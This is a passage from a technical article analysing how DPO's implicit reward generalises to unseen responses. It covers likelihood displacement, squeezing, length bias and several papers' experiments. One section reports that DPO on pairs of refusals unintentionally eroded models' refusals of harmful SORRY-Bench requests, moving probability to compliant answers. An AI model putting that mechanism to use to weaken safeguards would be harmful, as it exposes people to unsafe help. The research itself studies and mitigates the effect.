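The hidden representations are still there, but each of their products now has a coefficient ρ that depends on the tokens:

ρ = (1 if the two tokens are the same, otherwise 0) − p − q + s.

In this expression, p is the probability of the unseen response's token at the training position, q is the probability of the training token at the unseen response's position, and s is the inner product of the two next-token distributions. The coefficient lies between −2 and 2. It is positive when the tokens are identical, so reward spreads between similar contexts much as it does in an explicit model. It can be negative when the tokens differ, especially if each would have been likely in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

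For example, a prompt calls for a one-word answer, and "yes" is chosen and "no" is rejected. The table shows the probabilities the model gives to four words, which make s equal to 0.30. The last column is the coefficient for "yes" minus the coefficient for "no", in units of ηgβ²(h · h).

| Answer | Probability | Coefficient with chosen "yes" | Coefficient with rejected "no" | Change in implicit reward |
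|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.8 |
| certainly | 0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| no | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −1.2 |
| never | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.2 |

Raising "yes" lowers "certainly" twice as much as it lowers "never", because the probabilities at a position must sum to one and "certainly" is the stronger competitor. Lowering "no" restores half of what "certainly" lost and leaves "never" unchanged. Overall, "certainly" and "never" lose the same amount, so training on a label that favoured agreement has created no preference between these two words, which were not in the labelled pair.

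In longer responses the two effects may not balance, because the chosen and rejected tokens usually follow different texts. Suppose "certainly" appears in a sentence that resembles the chosen response up to the word "yes" with an inner product of 1, and the rejected response with an inner product of 0.2. Suppose "never" appears in a sentence with these two values swapped. With the coefficients from the table, the change is −0.4 + 0.04 = −0.36 for "certainly" and −0.04 for "never", so a label favouring agreement has moved the reward of an unseen agreement below that of an unseen refusal.

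The reward change for an actual response is the sum of many such terms, some positive and some negative, so the formula alone doesn't determine how often this reversal happens. It does show that similarity of meaning, which always helps in the explicit model with a frozen backbone, can move the reward in the wrong direction in the implicit model.

### Responses of a single token

The tie between "certainly" and "never" is an instance of what Razin and colleagues call Theorem 2. It makes three assumptions:

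- Training leaves the hidden representations fixed.
- Every response in the training set is a single token.
- Both kinds of reward model are able to rank every training pair correctly.

Training uses plain gradient descent with a small enough learning rate and starts from the reference model. Both responses in each test pair are single tokens that never appear as responses in the training set, though the prompt may appear there.

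The proof for the implicit reward is short. Take two tokens a and b as responses to the same prompt. Both log-probabilities contain the same normaliser, which cancels in the margin:

margin of a over b = β · [ (U_a − U_b) · h_x − (U_a⁰ − U_b⁰) · h_x ],

where the superscript 0 marks the values before training. The normaliser cancels in the training loss as well. For each training pair, the loss therefore depends only on the rows of U that belong to the chosen and the rejected token, and the gradient for every other row is zero. If a and b are both unseen, their rows keep their starting values and the margin is zero. This result is exact and holds after any number of steps, however the hidden representations are arranged.

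By the theorem, the implicit reward has an accuracy of 0.5 on such pairs, because every pair is a tie and the accuracy measure counts a tie as half a correct answer. The implied probability that a rater prefers a to b is 50% for each pair. In this respect the frozen network behaves like the free table, where labels on some responses create no margin between two others.

However, the row for "yes" is the same for every prompt, so raising the reward of "yes" for one prompt also raises it for others with similar representations. Im and Li proved in 2025, under conditions close to those of Theorem 2, that implicit rewards can generalise well to new prompts when the responses also occurred in training. Razin and colleagues contrast that result with their own and regard new responses as the more realistic case.

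Training the explicit reward model turns the vector u towards the direction that separates the chosen from the rejected representations in the training set with the widest gap. The theorem guarantees that, after enough steps, the model correctly ranks every unseen pair that this direction ranks correctly. That may include all unseen pairs if the representations capture the relevant meaning, but accuracy could fall below 0.5 if they don't.

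Unlike the implicit model, an explicit model can also be confidently wrong here. Since the labels never conflict, the vector u keeps growing, and the margins on unseen pairs grow with it whether or not they have the correct sign. The implicit reward can't rank the two tokens because it ties them, but its margin of zero reflects the fact that neither token has a label.

### What remains when the assumptions go

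Real DPO trains the backbone too, and this removes the exact tie. The rows of two unseen tokens still receive no gradient from the loss (unless the model uses the same matrix to read its input, as some small models do). But the representation of the prompt moves from h_x⁰ to h_x, and the margin becomes

β · (U_a − U_b) · (h_x − h_x⁰).

This extra term could help the implicit reward. A step that could move h_x freely would move it in the direction U_yw − U_yl, because that raises the chosen token's logit and lowers the rejected token's. The logit of a token with a row similar to the chosen token's would then rise too. Words with similar uses tend to have similar rows, so a label in favour of "yes" might raise the reward of "certainly" after all. How far h_x can move in that direction depends on the backbone.

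Razin and colleagues acknowledge that training the backbone adds terms, which they describe as hard to interpret because the terms depend on the architecture. They argue that these terms do not cancel the token effect, since their experiments trained all parameters and the results still matched the predictions. This argument is empirical, so it applies to other models and datasets only to the extent that the results generalise to them.

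Longer responses weaken the theorem in another way. In a preference dataset of ordinary size, nearly every common token occurs somewhere in a response. What is new about an unseen response is usually the combination of its tokens, and Theorem 2 does not cover that case. The double sum does cover it, but without a guarantee in either direction. (The experiments also used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's update, so even the first-order formula describes them only approximately.)

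### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on prompts from the Persona dataset, which ask a model whether it agrees with a statement. They wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected responses that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: no". They randomly assigned one chosen and one rejected response to each prompt. They trained on 80 prompts for 50 epochs and tested on another 40. For the paraphrases, they wrote two new agreements and two new disagreements, including "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

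They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model from each of four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The average accuracies were:

| Wording | Prompts | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Training and test | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased | Training | 1.00 | 0.022 |
| Paraphrased | Test | 1.00 | 0.019 |

The perfect score on test prompts with the original wording fits Im and Li's result. The scores on paraphrases are far worse than the ties in Theorem 2. A model with no information would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.02 means training created a consistent preference for the paraphrased disagreement. The standard deviation was below 0.04, and other learning rates and values of β from 0.005 to 0.1 gave similar results.

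The experiment is a clear demonstration that a reversal can happen, but weak evidence about how often it does. Two paraphrases on each side make only four different pairs, which recur across all the prompts. Their wording may also have contributed. Both paraphrased agreements open with "My", and so do two of the four rejected responses in the training set. By the arithmetic of the one-token example, every training pair with such a rejected response lowers "My" as a first word relative to "I", the opening of both paraphrased disagreements. ("I" also occurs in the other two rejected responses, but only in mid-sentence.)

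If this explains much of the result, the implicit reward still depended on surface wording, as Razin and colleagues argue. But the cause would be a word shared with the rejected responses rather than competition between synonyms. Swapping the openings of the paraphrases would distinguish between these two causes.

The explicit reward's perfect scores also fit the theory. Using the language models' representations from before training, Razin and colleagues computed the direction that best separates the original chosen and rejected responses. This direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models. So the representations already contained the information that the explicit reward needed.

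A third type of reward model helps locate the cause. Its reward is the probability that the language model assigns to the token "Yes" when given the prompt and response and asked whether the answer is correct. This reward is also a token probability, but not of the response's own tokens. In its first-order formula, the coefficient on the chosen response can't be negative. This model also ranked the paraphrases perfectly. On ordinary preference data, the reward types differ much less than on Persona, and the implicit reward sometimes does better when the subject changes as well as the wording.

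### Is generation the harder task?

A competing explanation is that the implicit reward may rank responses badly because its model has to learn a harder task. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and an explicit reward model only has to check answers, while the model behind the implicit reward also has to write them.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) extends this idea into a general explanation of why two-stage training tends to beat DPO. Under ideal conditions both methods lead to the same policy, as in the free table. The paper's hypothesis is that they differ in practice because networks need less data to learn simple functions. When the reward is simpler than the best policy, the first stage finds a simple reward, and the second stage only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all policies.

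In the supporting experiments, Pythia models summarised Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared their summaries to human-written ones. The model with 1.4 billion parameters won 49.7% of the comparisons after ordinary DPO and 52.2% after a second pass through the data. The researchers then trained an explicit reward model on the same preference pairs. They generated 25 summaries per prompt with the DPO model, and ran DPO again on the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest. This raised the win rate to 59.3% without any new human labels.

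*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* also tests cases where checking a summary is no easier than writing one. For two-word summaries, the extra round with the explicit reward model raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the true reward was the overlap with a hidden reference summary, so scoring a summary accurately would in effect require knowing the reference. The extra round brought no gain there, as the overlap score went from 0.354 to 0.352.

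These experiments compare policies, but the hypothesis also seeks to explain the accuracy of the rewards themselves, by claiming that an implicit reward must learn something as complex as a generator to fit the training pairs. Razin and colleagues dispute this claim. Their proof takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of every correct response by exp(δ/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. The resulting implicit reward ranks every correct response above every incorrect one by exactly δ, so any positive δ gives perfect accuracy. Yet with β at 0.01 and δ at 0.001, the probability of writing a correct response rises by a factor of at most 1.11.

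The proof shows that such a model exists but doesn't show that training finds it. DPO keeps enlarging the margins, and with a δ of 0.7 and the same β, the permitted factor would be about 10³⁰, which is too large to restrict anything. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment tests what training does. Each graph had ten points and one planted round trip, and every other possible connection had a 20% chance of being included. Razin and colleagues trained on 1,000 graphs and tested on 200.

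The trained model ranked valid cycles almost perfectly but never wrote one. It made one attempt at each graph in both sets and failed all 1,200, so its true success rate could be as high as about 0.25%. Even that rate is far too low for the ranking to depend on an ability to generate valid cycles. Larger and smaller graphs gave similar results.

This refutes the claim that an implicit reward must learn to generate before it can rank, but it does not show that the implicit reward is equally good at every kind of checking. An ordering of the points fails if two consecutive points are not connected, so a model can lower the probability of the token where the fault appears. The task therefore suits a reward made up of token probabilities. Razin and colleagues leave open whether implicit rewards do worse when the last token changes the meaning of the whole response.

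The two explanations conflict directly when responses are one token long. Generating a response then only requires scoring every token and picking the best one, so it is no harder than checking. Theorem 2 still predicts a large difference between implicit and explicit rewards on unseen tokens, so the generation gap can't be the cause of that difference. The token-level explanation fits the two-word summaries less well, because it gives no obvious reason why the benefit of an explicit reward model should almost disappear for short texts. But that experiment measured the summaries that the policies wrote, not how accurately the rewards ranked them. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of generation may explain differences between policies trained by DPO and by the two-stage route.

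The two papers also differ on the role of the reference model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, the likelihood of held-out labels for the 1.4-billion-parameter model was 0.593 under an explicit reward, 0.567 under an implicit reward without a reference model and 0.526 under the standard DPO reward. Including the reference model thus accounted for more than half of the gap between the explicit and standard DPO rewards, and for about four fifths of it with 2.8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues removed the reference model from an 8-billion-parameter implicit reward and found that it was still weak on reworded responses. The findings are compatible because likelihood depends on the size of the reward margins and accuracy only on their sign, so a reference model could distort the sizes without causing the ranking failures on new wording.

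### Rewards for part of a response

An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so the sum over the first part of a response can serve as a score for that part. Developers use these scores, called implicit process rewards, to credit individual steps of a solution without collecting labels for each step. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits only the total for the complete response, even though the scores are applied to partial responses.

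The preference labels do not determine how a solution's total reward is divided among its steps. If a two-step solution has a total reward of 0.5, the steps might contribute 0.5 and 0, or −0.2 and 0.7, and the training loss is the same. The first step's score is therefore an extrapolation even when the complete solution was in the training data. Shared parameters determine the division, just as they determine the reward of a response that was not in any training comparison.

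*Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) reports that token-level process rewards can fit their training data as well as explicit ones but often generalise poorly. It attributes this to noise, since a single outcome has to supply the credit for every token. Competition between similar words is a different cause and needs a different test. More labelled outcomes should average out the noise, but they would help with a reworded response only if some contained the new wording.

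## Where does the probability taken from the training responses go?

In many DPO runs, the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls along with that of the rejected ones, even as the loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). It can happen because the loss depends only on the margin, which grows whenever the rejected response's log-probability falls further than the chosen one's. But the probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so at least one other response must have become more likely. Its implicit reward is now positive, although no rater has compared it with another response.

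### How much has to move

The policy's probability for a response is π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β), by the definition of the implicit reward. Summing over all responses to a prompt gives

Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y)/β) = 1.

If some responses have negative rewards, others must therefore have positive ones, but the equation barely constrains how positive they are. If two responses with reference probabilities of 10⁻⁴⁰ each became impossible, the probabilities of the rest could make up the loss by growing by a factor of 1 + 2 · 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small a change to detect.

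Larger shifts come from changes in next-token probabilities, which many responses share. Suppose the log-probability of a 100-token chosen response falls by 12, spread evenly across the tokens. A token that had a probability of 0.50 given the preceding text now has 0.44, and the other tokens at that position gain 0.06 between them. The same happens at the next position and in similar texts. The fall in a training pair's probability is mostly a symptom of these shifts, so the question is which continuations gain across all these positions.

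### Is some fall to be expected?

Before DPO, developers often fine-tune the model on the chosen responses, and the result becomes the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues repeat an argument that the chosen responses should then lose probability. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the implicit reward is

average of r̂(x, y) = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ).

This average is therefore zero at the start and turns negative as soon as the policy changes. If fine-tuning has made the reference model's responses resemble the chosen ones, the average reward of the chosen responses should do about the same.

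In their summarisation experiments, as the average reward of held-out chosen responses fell, GPT-4's preference for the trained models' summaries first rose and then fell. The early part of the decline in reward therefore coincided with better summaries, by GPT-4's judgement. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes earlier work that used the same identity to conclude that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of the chosen response.

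Chosen responses do not inevitably lose probability. The identity covers everything the reference model might write, whereas the chosen responses are a selection. If the reference model wrote both responses in each pair, the identity applies to the two together, and the chosen ones can gain while the rejected ones lose more. Measurements also vary a lot between models. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, found that DPO on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations, lowered the log-probability of chosen responses by 11.90 in Pythia-410M but by only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, the log-probability of LLaMA-7B's chosen responses rose by 1.13. Razin and colleagues also observed displacement in base models that had not been fine-tuned first, so prior fine-tuning is not a necessary condition.

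Even where the argument holds, it explains only why the average falls. It applies whether the policy moves probability to better responses or to worse ones.

### When "No" loses to "Yes"

Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. To see which happens, they tested DPO on a single prompt with one-token responses. The prompts again came from the Persona dataset. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on one random prompt and repeated this ten times for each pair of tokens. The table gives the largest average drop during training.

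| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a leading space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
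| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

The size of the fall in a training response's probability does not indicate how much harm results. For example, "Yes" almost disappeared from Llama-3-8B's answers, but another spelling of the same word replaced it. The harmful cases were those in which the chosen and rejected tokens meant nearly the same thing.

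Where the probability goes depends on the direction in which training pushes the prompt's hidden representation, which is U_chosen − U_rejected. Razin and colleagues prove that, apart from a term common to all tokens, the log-probability of any third token grows in proportion to the inner product of its row of U with this difference. Their proof treats every hidden representation as a free parameter.

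Suppose the rows have two coordinates, one for agreement and one for how natural the word is as a plain answer:

- "No" is (−1, 1).
- "Never" is (−2, 0).
- "Yes" is (1, 1).

The difference between "No" and "Never" is (1, 1). Its inner product with "Yes" is 2, with "No" 0 and with "Never" −2. Both training tokens express disagreement, but "Never" expresses it more strongly, so the difference points towards agreement. "Yes" therefore gains the most, even though the label compares only "No" and "Never". Training also adjusts the rows themselves, which favours "No", so whether "No" falls depends on the balance of the two effects.

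For longer responses, the analysis leads to a score of how much a pair will contribute to displacement, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). With H_w and H_l as the sums of the hidden representations along the chosen and the rejected response, it is

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖².

The researchers sorted the UltraFeedback pairs by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512. Chosen responses gained probability in the groups with low scores and lost more of it as the scores rose. Two simpler measures of similarity, the edit distance between the responses and the product of their last hidden representations, did not predict the losses.

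### Refusals that turn into compliance

The same team then trained models to refuse harmful requests. They took prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two responses to each. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred response when both had the same label. Both models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the preference pairs consisted of two refusals.

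On the training prompts, DPO lowered Gemma's refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on held-out prompts. No pair in the data ranked a compliant response above a refusal. Pairs of two refusals trained the models to prefer one refusal over the other, but both refusals lost probability, which went largely to compliant responses.

The rewards behind this change are small. Llama's refusals fell by a factor of 2.2 and its compliant responses rose by a factor of 2.6. If we treat all refusals as one response and the rates as probabilities, then at β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are −0.08 and +0.10. They imply a 54% probability that a rater prefers compliance, which someone who inspected only the rewards might take for near indifference.

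Keeping just the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after a correction for length, prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a fine-tuning term to the loss did. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant responses, so much of its benefit may come from a property already visible in the judge's labels. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but the refusal rate dropped again when more were kept, so the filter has to discard at least about 85% of the data.

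In the one-token experiments, the researchers measured the probabilities of unseen responses directly. In the refusal experiment, they measured what kinds of response the model wrote, which shows which kinds gained probability but not which specific responses did.

### Pushing down what is already unlikely

Ren and Sutherland, in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (2024), gave a different account of where the lost probability goes, which they named the squeezing effect. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* summarises it as DPO moving probability from all other responses to the one the model is most confident in. The effect comes from the softmax function, and Mouiche and Bahi reproduced it in a simple classifier without a language model.

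A gradient step of size c that lowers the log-probability of a response y changes the logit of y by −c · (1 − p_y) and the logit of every other response j by +c · p_j. The most likely of the other responses therefore gets the largest logit increase. The table shows one step with c = 1 on four responses whose logits can change independently.

| Response | Before | D pushed down | A pushed down | D pushed down and C pushed up |
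|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.683 | 0.439 | 0.523 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.253 | 0.442 | 0.261 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.062 | 0.108 | 0.213 |
| D | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.003 |

Pushing down D, which was already unlikely, frees less than 0.008 of probability, but A gains 0.083. Almost all of A's gain comes from B and C, even though the step targets only D. Four more such steps bring A to 0.97. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over B, C and D.

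The last column shows why squeezing doesn't follow from the DPO loss alone. When C is the chosen response, raising it shifts the logits of A and B, and lowering the rejected response shifts each of them back by exactly the same amount. C therefore gains probability, while A and B keep their ratio of two to one. Squeezing requires the upward and downward pushes to act in different contexts. They normally do in longer responses, because once the chosen and rejected responses diverge, their tokens follow different text. After the words of the rejected response, little offsets the downward push, so the most likely continuation gains probability.

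Mouiche and Bahi looked for the effect in Pythia-410M, trained for five epochs on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. They scored several kinds of text before and after DPO, including unrelated texts such as answers to other prompts and scrambled words. The last column shows the average changes multiplied by their β of 0.1.

| Text | Change in log-probability | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Model's likeliest output | +5.85 | +0.59 |
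| Chosen responses | −11.90 | −1.19 |
| Rejected responses | −26.35 | −2.64 |
| Unrelated texts | −27.55 | −2.76 |

This direct measurement of text outside the preference pairs matches the squeezing account. The implicit reward for the model's most likely output is 1.78 higher than for the chosen responses, which implies an 86% preference for that output, although no label supports that preference. Unrelated text lost even more probability than the rejected responses, so the implicit reward did not rise for unseen text in general.

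The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. A later analysis in the paper, which used the same model and dataset and reportedly the same training budget, gives the loss of the chosen responses under DPO as 4.84 instead of 11.90.

### Scattered or concentrated?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, expect a wider spread, which they call the dispersion effect. They start from the gradients of the loss with respect to the two probabilities, whose ratio is

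(∂L/∂π(y_l)) / (∂L/∂π(y_w)) = −π(y_w) / π(y_l).

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.5 and the rejected one 0.001, the gradient for the rejected response is 500 times larger. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the gradient for the chosen response vanishes. Yan and colleagues argue that training then does little except suppress the rejected response, which also lowers the probability of the chosen one because the two share tokens and patterns. They say the probability lost by both responses will "randomly disperse into other unseen responses".

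The ratio overstates the imbalance. With respect to log-probabilities, which are closer to what the network adjusts, the two gradients always have equal size and opposite signs. Yan and colleagues note in an appendix that the gradients of the two responses are on the same scale for single tokens. The imbalance therefore can't explain why the chosen response's probability falls unless the shared tokens are also taken into account. The derivation doesn't involve any other responses, so it doesn't show that the lost probability goes to them at random.

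Their toy experiment does measure the probability of unseen responses. A small network assigns probabilities to ten responses for each of four prompts. Four of the ten are chosen responses, four are rejected, and two never occur in the data. The chosen responses first gained probability and later lost it, while the average probability of the two unseen responses rose. When all eight training responses started with a probability of 0.12, as if the model had written them, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and the unseen ones gained little. Dispersion was stronger when the training responses started at 0.02. With only two unseen responses, the experiment can't show whether probability scatters across many unseen responses or concentrates on a few.

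Yan and colleagues also trained two Baichuan2 language models on mathematics problems. In those experiments they tracked the log-probabilities of the training responses and the quality of the answers, so any gain in the probability of unseen responses has to be inferred. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 37.1% of answers earned full marks after DPO on responses sampled from the same model family, compared with 26.8% after DPO on pairs in which both responses came from elsewhere, and 32.2% without DPO. For the 33-billion-parameter model, the two kinds of data gave similar results, 47.5% and 46.6%.

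Rafailov and colleagues used a tree-shaped toy problem that is closer to how a language model generates text. The model makes three choices in a row, each from three options, which gives 27 possible sequences, few enough to track every one. They first trained a small recurrent network to imitate three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC. All three methods moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences outside the pair, at values of β from 0.01 to 0.5. Only a few of these outside sequences gained probability.

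Repeated DPO runs gave different results, and in some runs the chosen sequence kept much of its probability. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the variation to the many minima of the loss. If they are right, where the probability goes depends partly on chance. Within one run, it still concentrates in a few places, so the word "dispersion" wrongly suggests an even spread.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) provides less direct evidence. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen 0.5B for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback and tracked log [π(y_w|x) + π(y_l|x)], the log of the training pair's total probability. It fell steadily under DPO, and they conclude that the model shifts probability to responses outside the data, including irrelevant ones. At least one other response must have gained probability, but the pair's total doesn't show which responses gained or by how much, and the freed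 probability is tiny for full-length responses. They observed unseen responses only in a toy experiment with four prompts and four responses per prompt, where DPO failed to suppress some of the two unlabelled responses for each prompt.

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, offer a theorem about the destination. To first order, a DPO step lowers the chosen response when

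‖∇log π(y_w)‖² < ∇log π(y_w) · ∇log π(y_l),

which requires the two responses to have similar gradients. According to the theorem, the rejected response then doesn't gain either, and the probability flows mainly to y*, the likeliest output. If only the rejected response falls, the probability goes to the chosen response or to y*, depending on their initial probabilities and gradients.

The first part can't hold in general. By the first-order formula for unseen responses, y* gains probability only if its gradient aligns better with that of the chosen response than with that of the rejected one, and the condition above doesn't involve the gradient of y*. The theorem also treats y* and the chosen response as different outputs. In the OLMo-1B experiment, "No" was the most likely output, with a probability of 0.85, yet it lost almost all of that probability to other tokens, including "Yes". The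 probability often moves to the most likely output, but the geometry of the representations can shift it to others.

Jian and colleagues tested the theorem by prompting Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 11 × 12. From 500 sampled responses, they took five correct ones as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. They left the most likely output out of the training data, measured its probability directly during training, and found that it rose. But the probability of the chosen responses rose too, so the test bears only on the second part of the theorem. The test also covers just one prompt, and the rise would be harmless if the most likely output was correct.

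### Keeping the chosen response up

The fixes proposed alongside these findings act on the training pair, unlike methods based on pessimism, which directly lower the rewards of poorly covered responses. One fix, used by Yan and colleagues, is to add an ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response. Cho and colleagues warn that this added loss can dominate the DPO loss. With β at 0.1 and a weight of 1 on the added term, it pushes the chosen response's probability up at least ten times as hard as the DPO loss does. In their Qwen runs, the policy drifted far from the reference model.

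Yan and colleagues also tried a smaller β for the rejected response than for the chosen one, which slows the fall in the rejected response's probability. With the chosen response's β at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's β to about 0.08 improved the poems the model wrote, but lowering it further did not reliably help.

Cho and colleagues' method, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture, λπ_θ + (1 − λ)π_ref. The mixture never falls below (1 − λ)π_ref, so once the policy's probability for the rejected response reaches zero, the loss can fall further only if the chosen response's probability rises. They prove that, for a single pair and as long as the loss never rises, the chosen response keeps at least 1 − λ of its reference probability. At λ = 0.5, its log-probability can therefore fall by no more than 0.69. In one run each, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored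 27.15 with Bounded-DPO and 25.25 with DPO on IFEval, a test of instruction following.

The optimum of Bounded-DPO for that single pair gives the chosen response a probability of one. Unseen responses no longer gain probability, but they all end up with an implicit reward of minus infinity, however good they are. The labels don't justify this penalty any more than the earlier gains.

Jian and colleagues combine fine-tuning and DPO in one nested optimisation and add a penalty whenever the rejected response's gradient has a larger norm than the chosen response's. If the chosen response's gradient has the larger norm, a small enough step can't lower that response's probability.

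Gate-DPO, Mouiche and Bahi's method, targets squeezing. It multiplies the log-ratio of the rejected response by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the response becomes less likely, so training no longer pushes strongly to lower the probability of text the model is already unlikely to write. In Pythia-410M, with the version that uses the average token probability, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 1.17 instead of falling by 11.90, and that of unrelated texts fell by 1.42 instead of 27.55. The margin between chosen and rejected responses grew by 8.48 instead of 14.45.

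Existing variants that limit how far the rewards can move achieved much of this without a gate. The chosen responses lost only 0.95 under IPO, which sets a finite target for the margin. They gained 1.03 under Cal-DPO, which sets targets of +0.5 and −0.5 for the two implicit rewards and so fixes their level as well as their difference.

It is less clear whether the gated models write better responses. They had win rates of 52.0% to 68.7% against their ungated counterparts across all 32 comparisons judged by GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, but every comparison used the same 30 prompts. With so few prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

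## How does the implicit reward behave on responses unlike the training data?

Researchers can test implicit rewards on text outside the preference data by comparing the rewards with features of the text or with new preference labels. The first such measurements date from 2024, and one concerned length.

### Longer answers, higher rewards

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on Anthropic-HH (also called HH-RLHF) and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen responses are on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in Anthropic-HH and 8% longer in the summaries, and lengths within each group vary far more than that.

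The researchers computed the implicit reward, with β at 0.1, for the responses in the datasets and for responses the trained model wrote, which were about twice as long on average. The reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset responses. But on the model's own responses, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68).

Some of these models were trained with a length correction, which adds α times the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses to the margin in the loss. This term accounts for part of the preference for longer responses, so the log-ratios need to account for less of it. With a strong correction, the implicit reward correlated negatively with length on the dataset responses but still rose with length on the model's own responses. The correction kept the model's answers close to their original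 length, but a check on the preference data alone would have been misleading about how the reward varies with length on other responses.

Part of the correlation between length and implicit reward on the model's own responses arises because the reward is a sum over tokens. When the policy writes the text, the expected log-ratio of each next token equals the KL divergence between the policy's and the reference model's next-token distributions, which is never negative. If this divergence averages 0.05 per token and β = 0.1, the expected reward is 0.5 for a 100-token answer and 1.0 for a 200-token answer, even if the policy has learned nothing about length. The regression can't separate this effect from a learned preference for long text.

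A second study suggests that arithmetic is not the whole explanation. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the equation

log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] = γ · (length of y) + error

to responses that Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters wrote for held-out prompts, with a separate fit for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained more of the variance in smaller models, especially in the one with 1 billion parameters. At every size, it also explained more when the policy had a smaller KL budget, meaning that training had kept it closer to the reference model.

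Arithmetic drift alone would produce the opposite pattern. For two similar models, the drift per token is proportional to their KL divergence, while the random variation around it is proportional to the square root of that divergence. As the divergence shrinks, the drift should therefore shrink faster than the random variation, and length should explain less of the variance if the spread of lengths stays about the same.

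Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with limited capacity, either because it is small or because it must stay close to the reference model, relies more on simple features when it extrapolates. Length is the only feature in their regression, so the broader claim about simple features remains untested. Their trend suggests that length matters less in larger models, but the largest model they measured has 6.9 billion parameters.

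### Ranking pairs from other datasets

A reward that rises with length could still rank most responses correctly, so Lin and colleagues tested the accuracy of implicit and explicit rewards. They started from three instruction-tuned models with 2 or 7 billion parameters and trained both kinds of reward separately on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF and a set of conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They then tested each reward on labelled pairs held out from its training dataset and on labelled pairs from five other datasets. The table gives the accuracies, averaged over the three training sets.

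| Model | Same dataset, explicit | Same dataset, implicit | Other datasets, explicit | Other datasets, implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.5% | 73.4% | 64.0% | 60.3% |
| Gemma-7B | 77.8% | 78.8% | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 77.6% | 77.8% | 67.3% | 64.1% |

On the same dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in more than 90%. Under this distribution shift, the implicit reward was less accurate by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. This gap is consistent but small compared with the overall drop in accuracy on the other datasets, which was about 10 points for the explicit reward and about 13 for the implicit reward.

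A new dataset usually brings both new prompts and new kinds of response, so Lin and colleagues tried to test the two shifts separately with Gemma-2B. For the response shift, they kept the validation prompts of UltraFeedback, had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, and had GPT-4 label them. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in both tests. The response test is cleaner because the prompt test also changed the responses. Summaries of news articles differ from summaries of Reddit posts in content and vocabulary.

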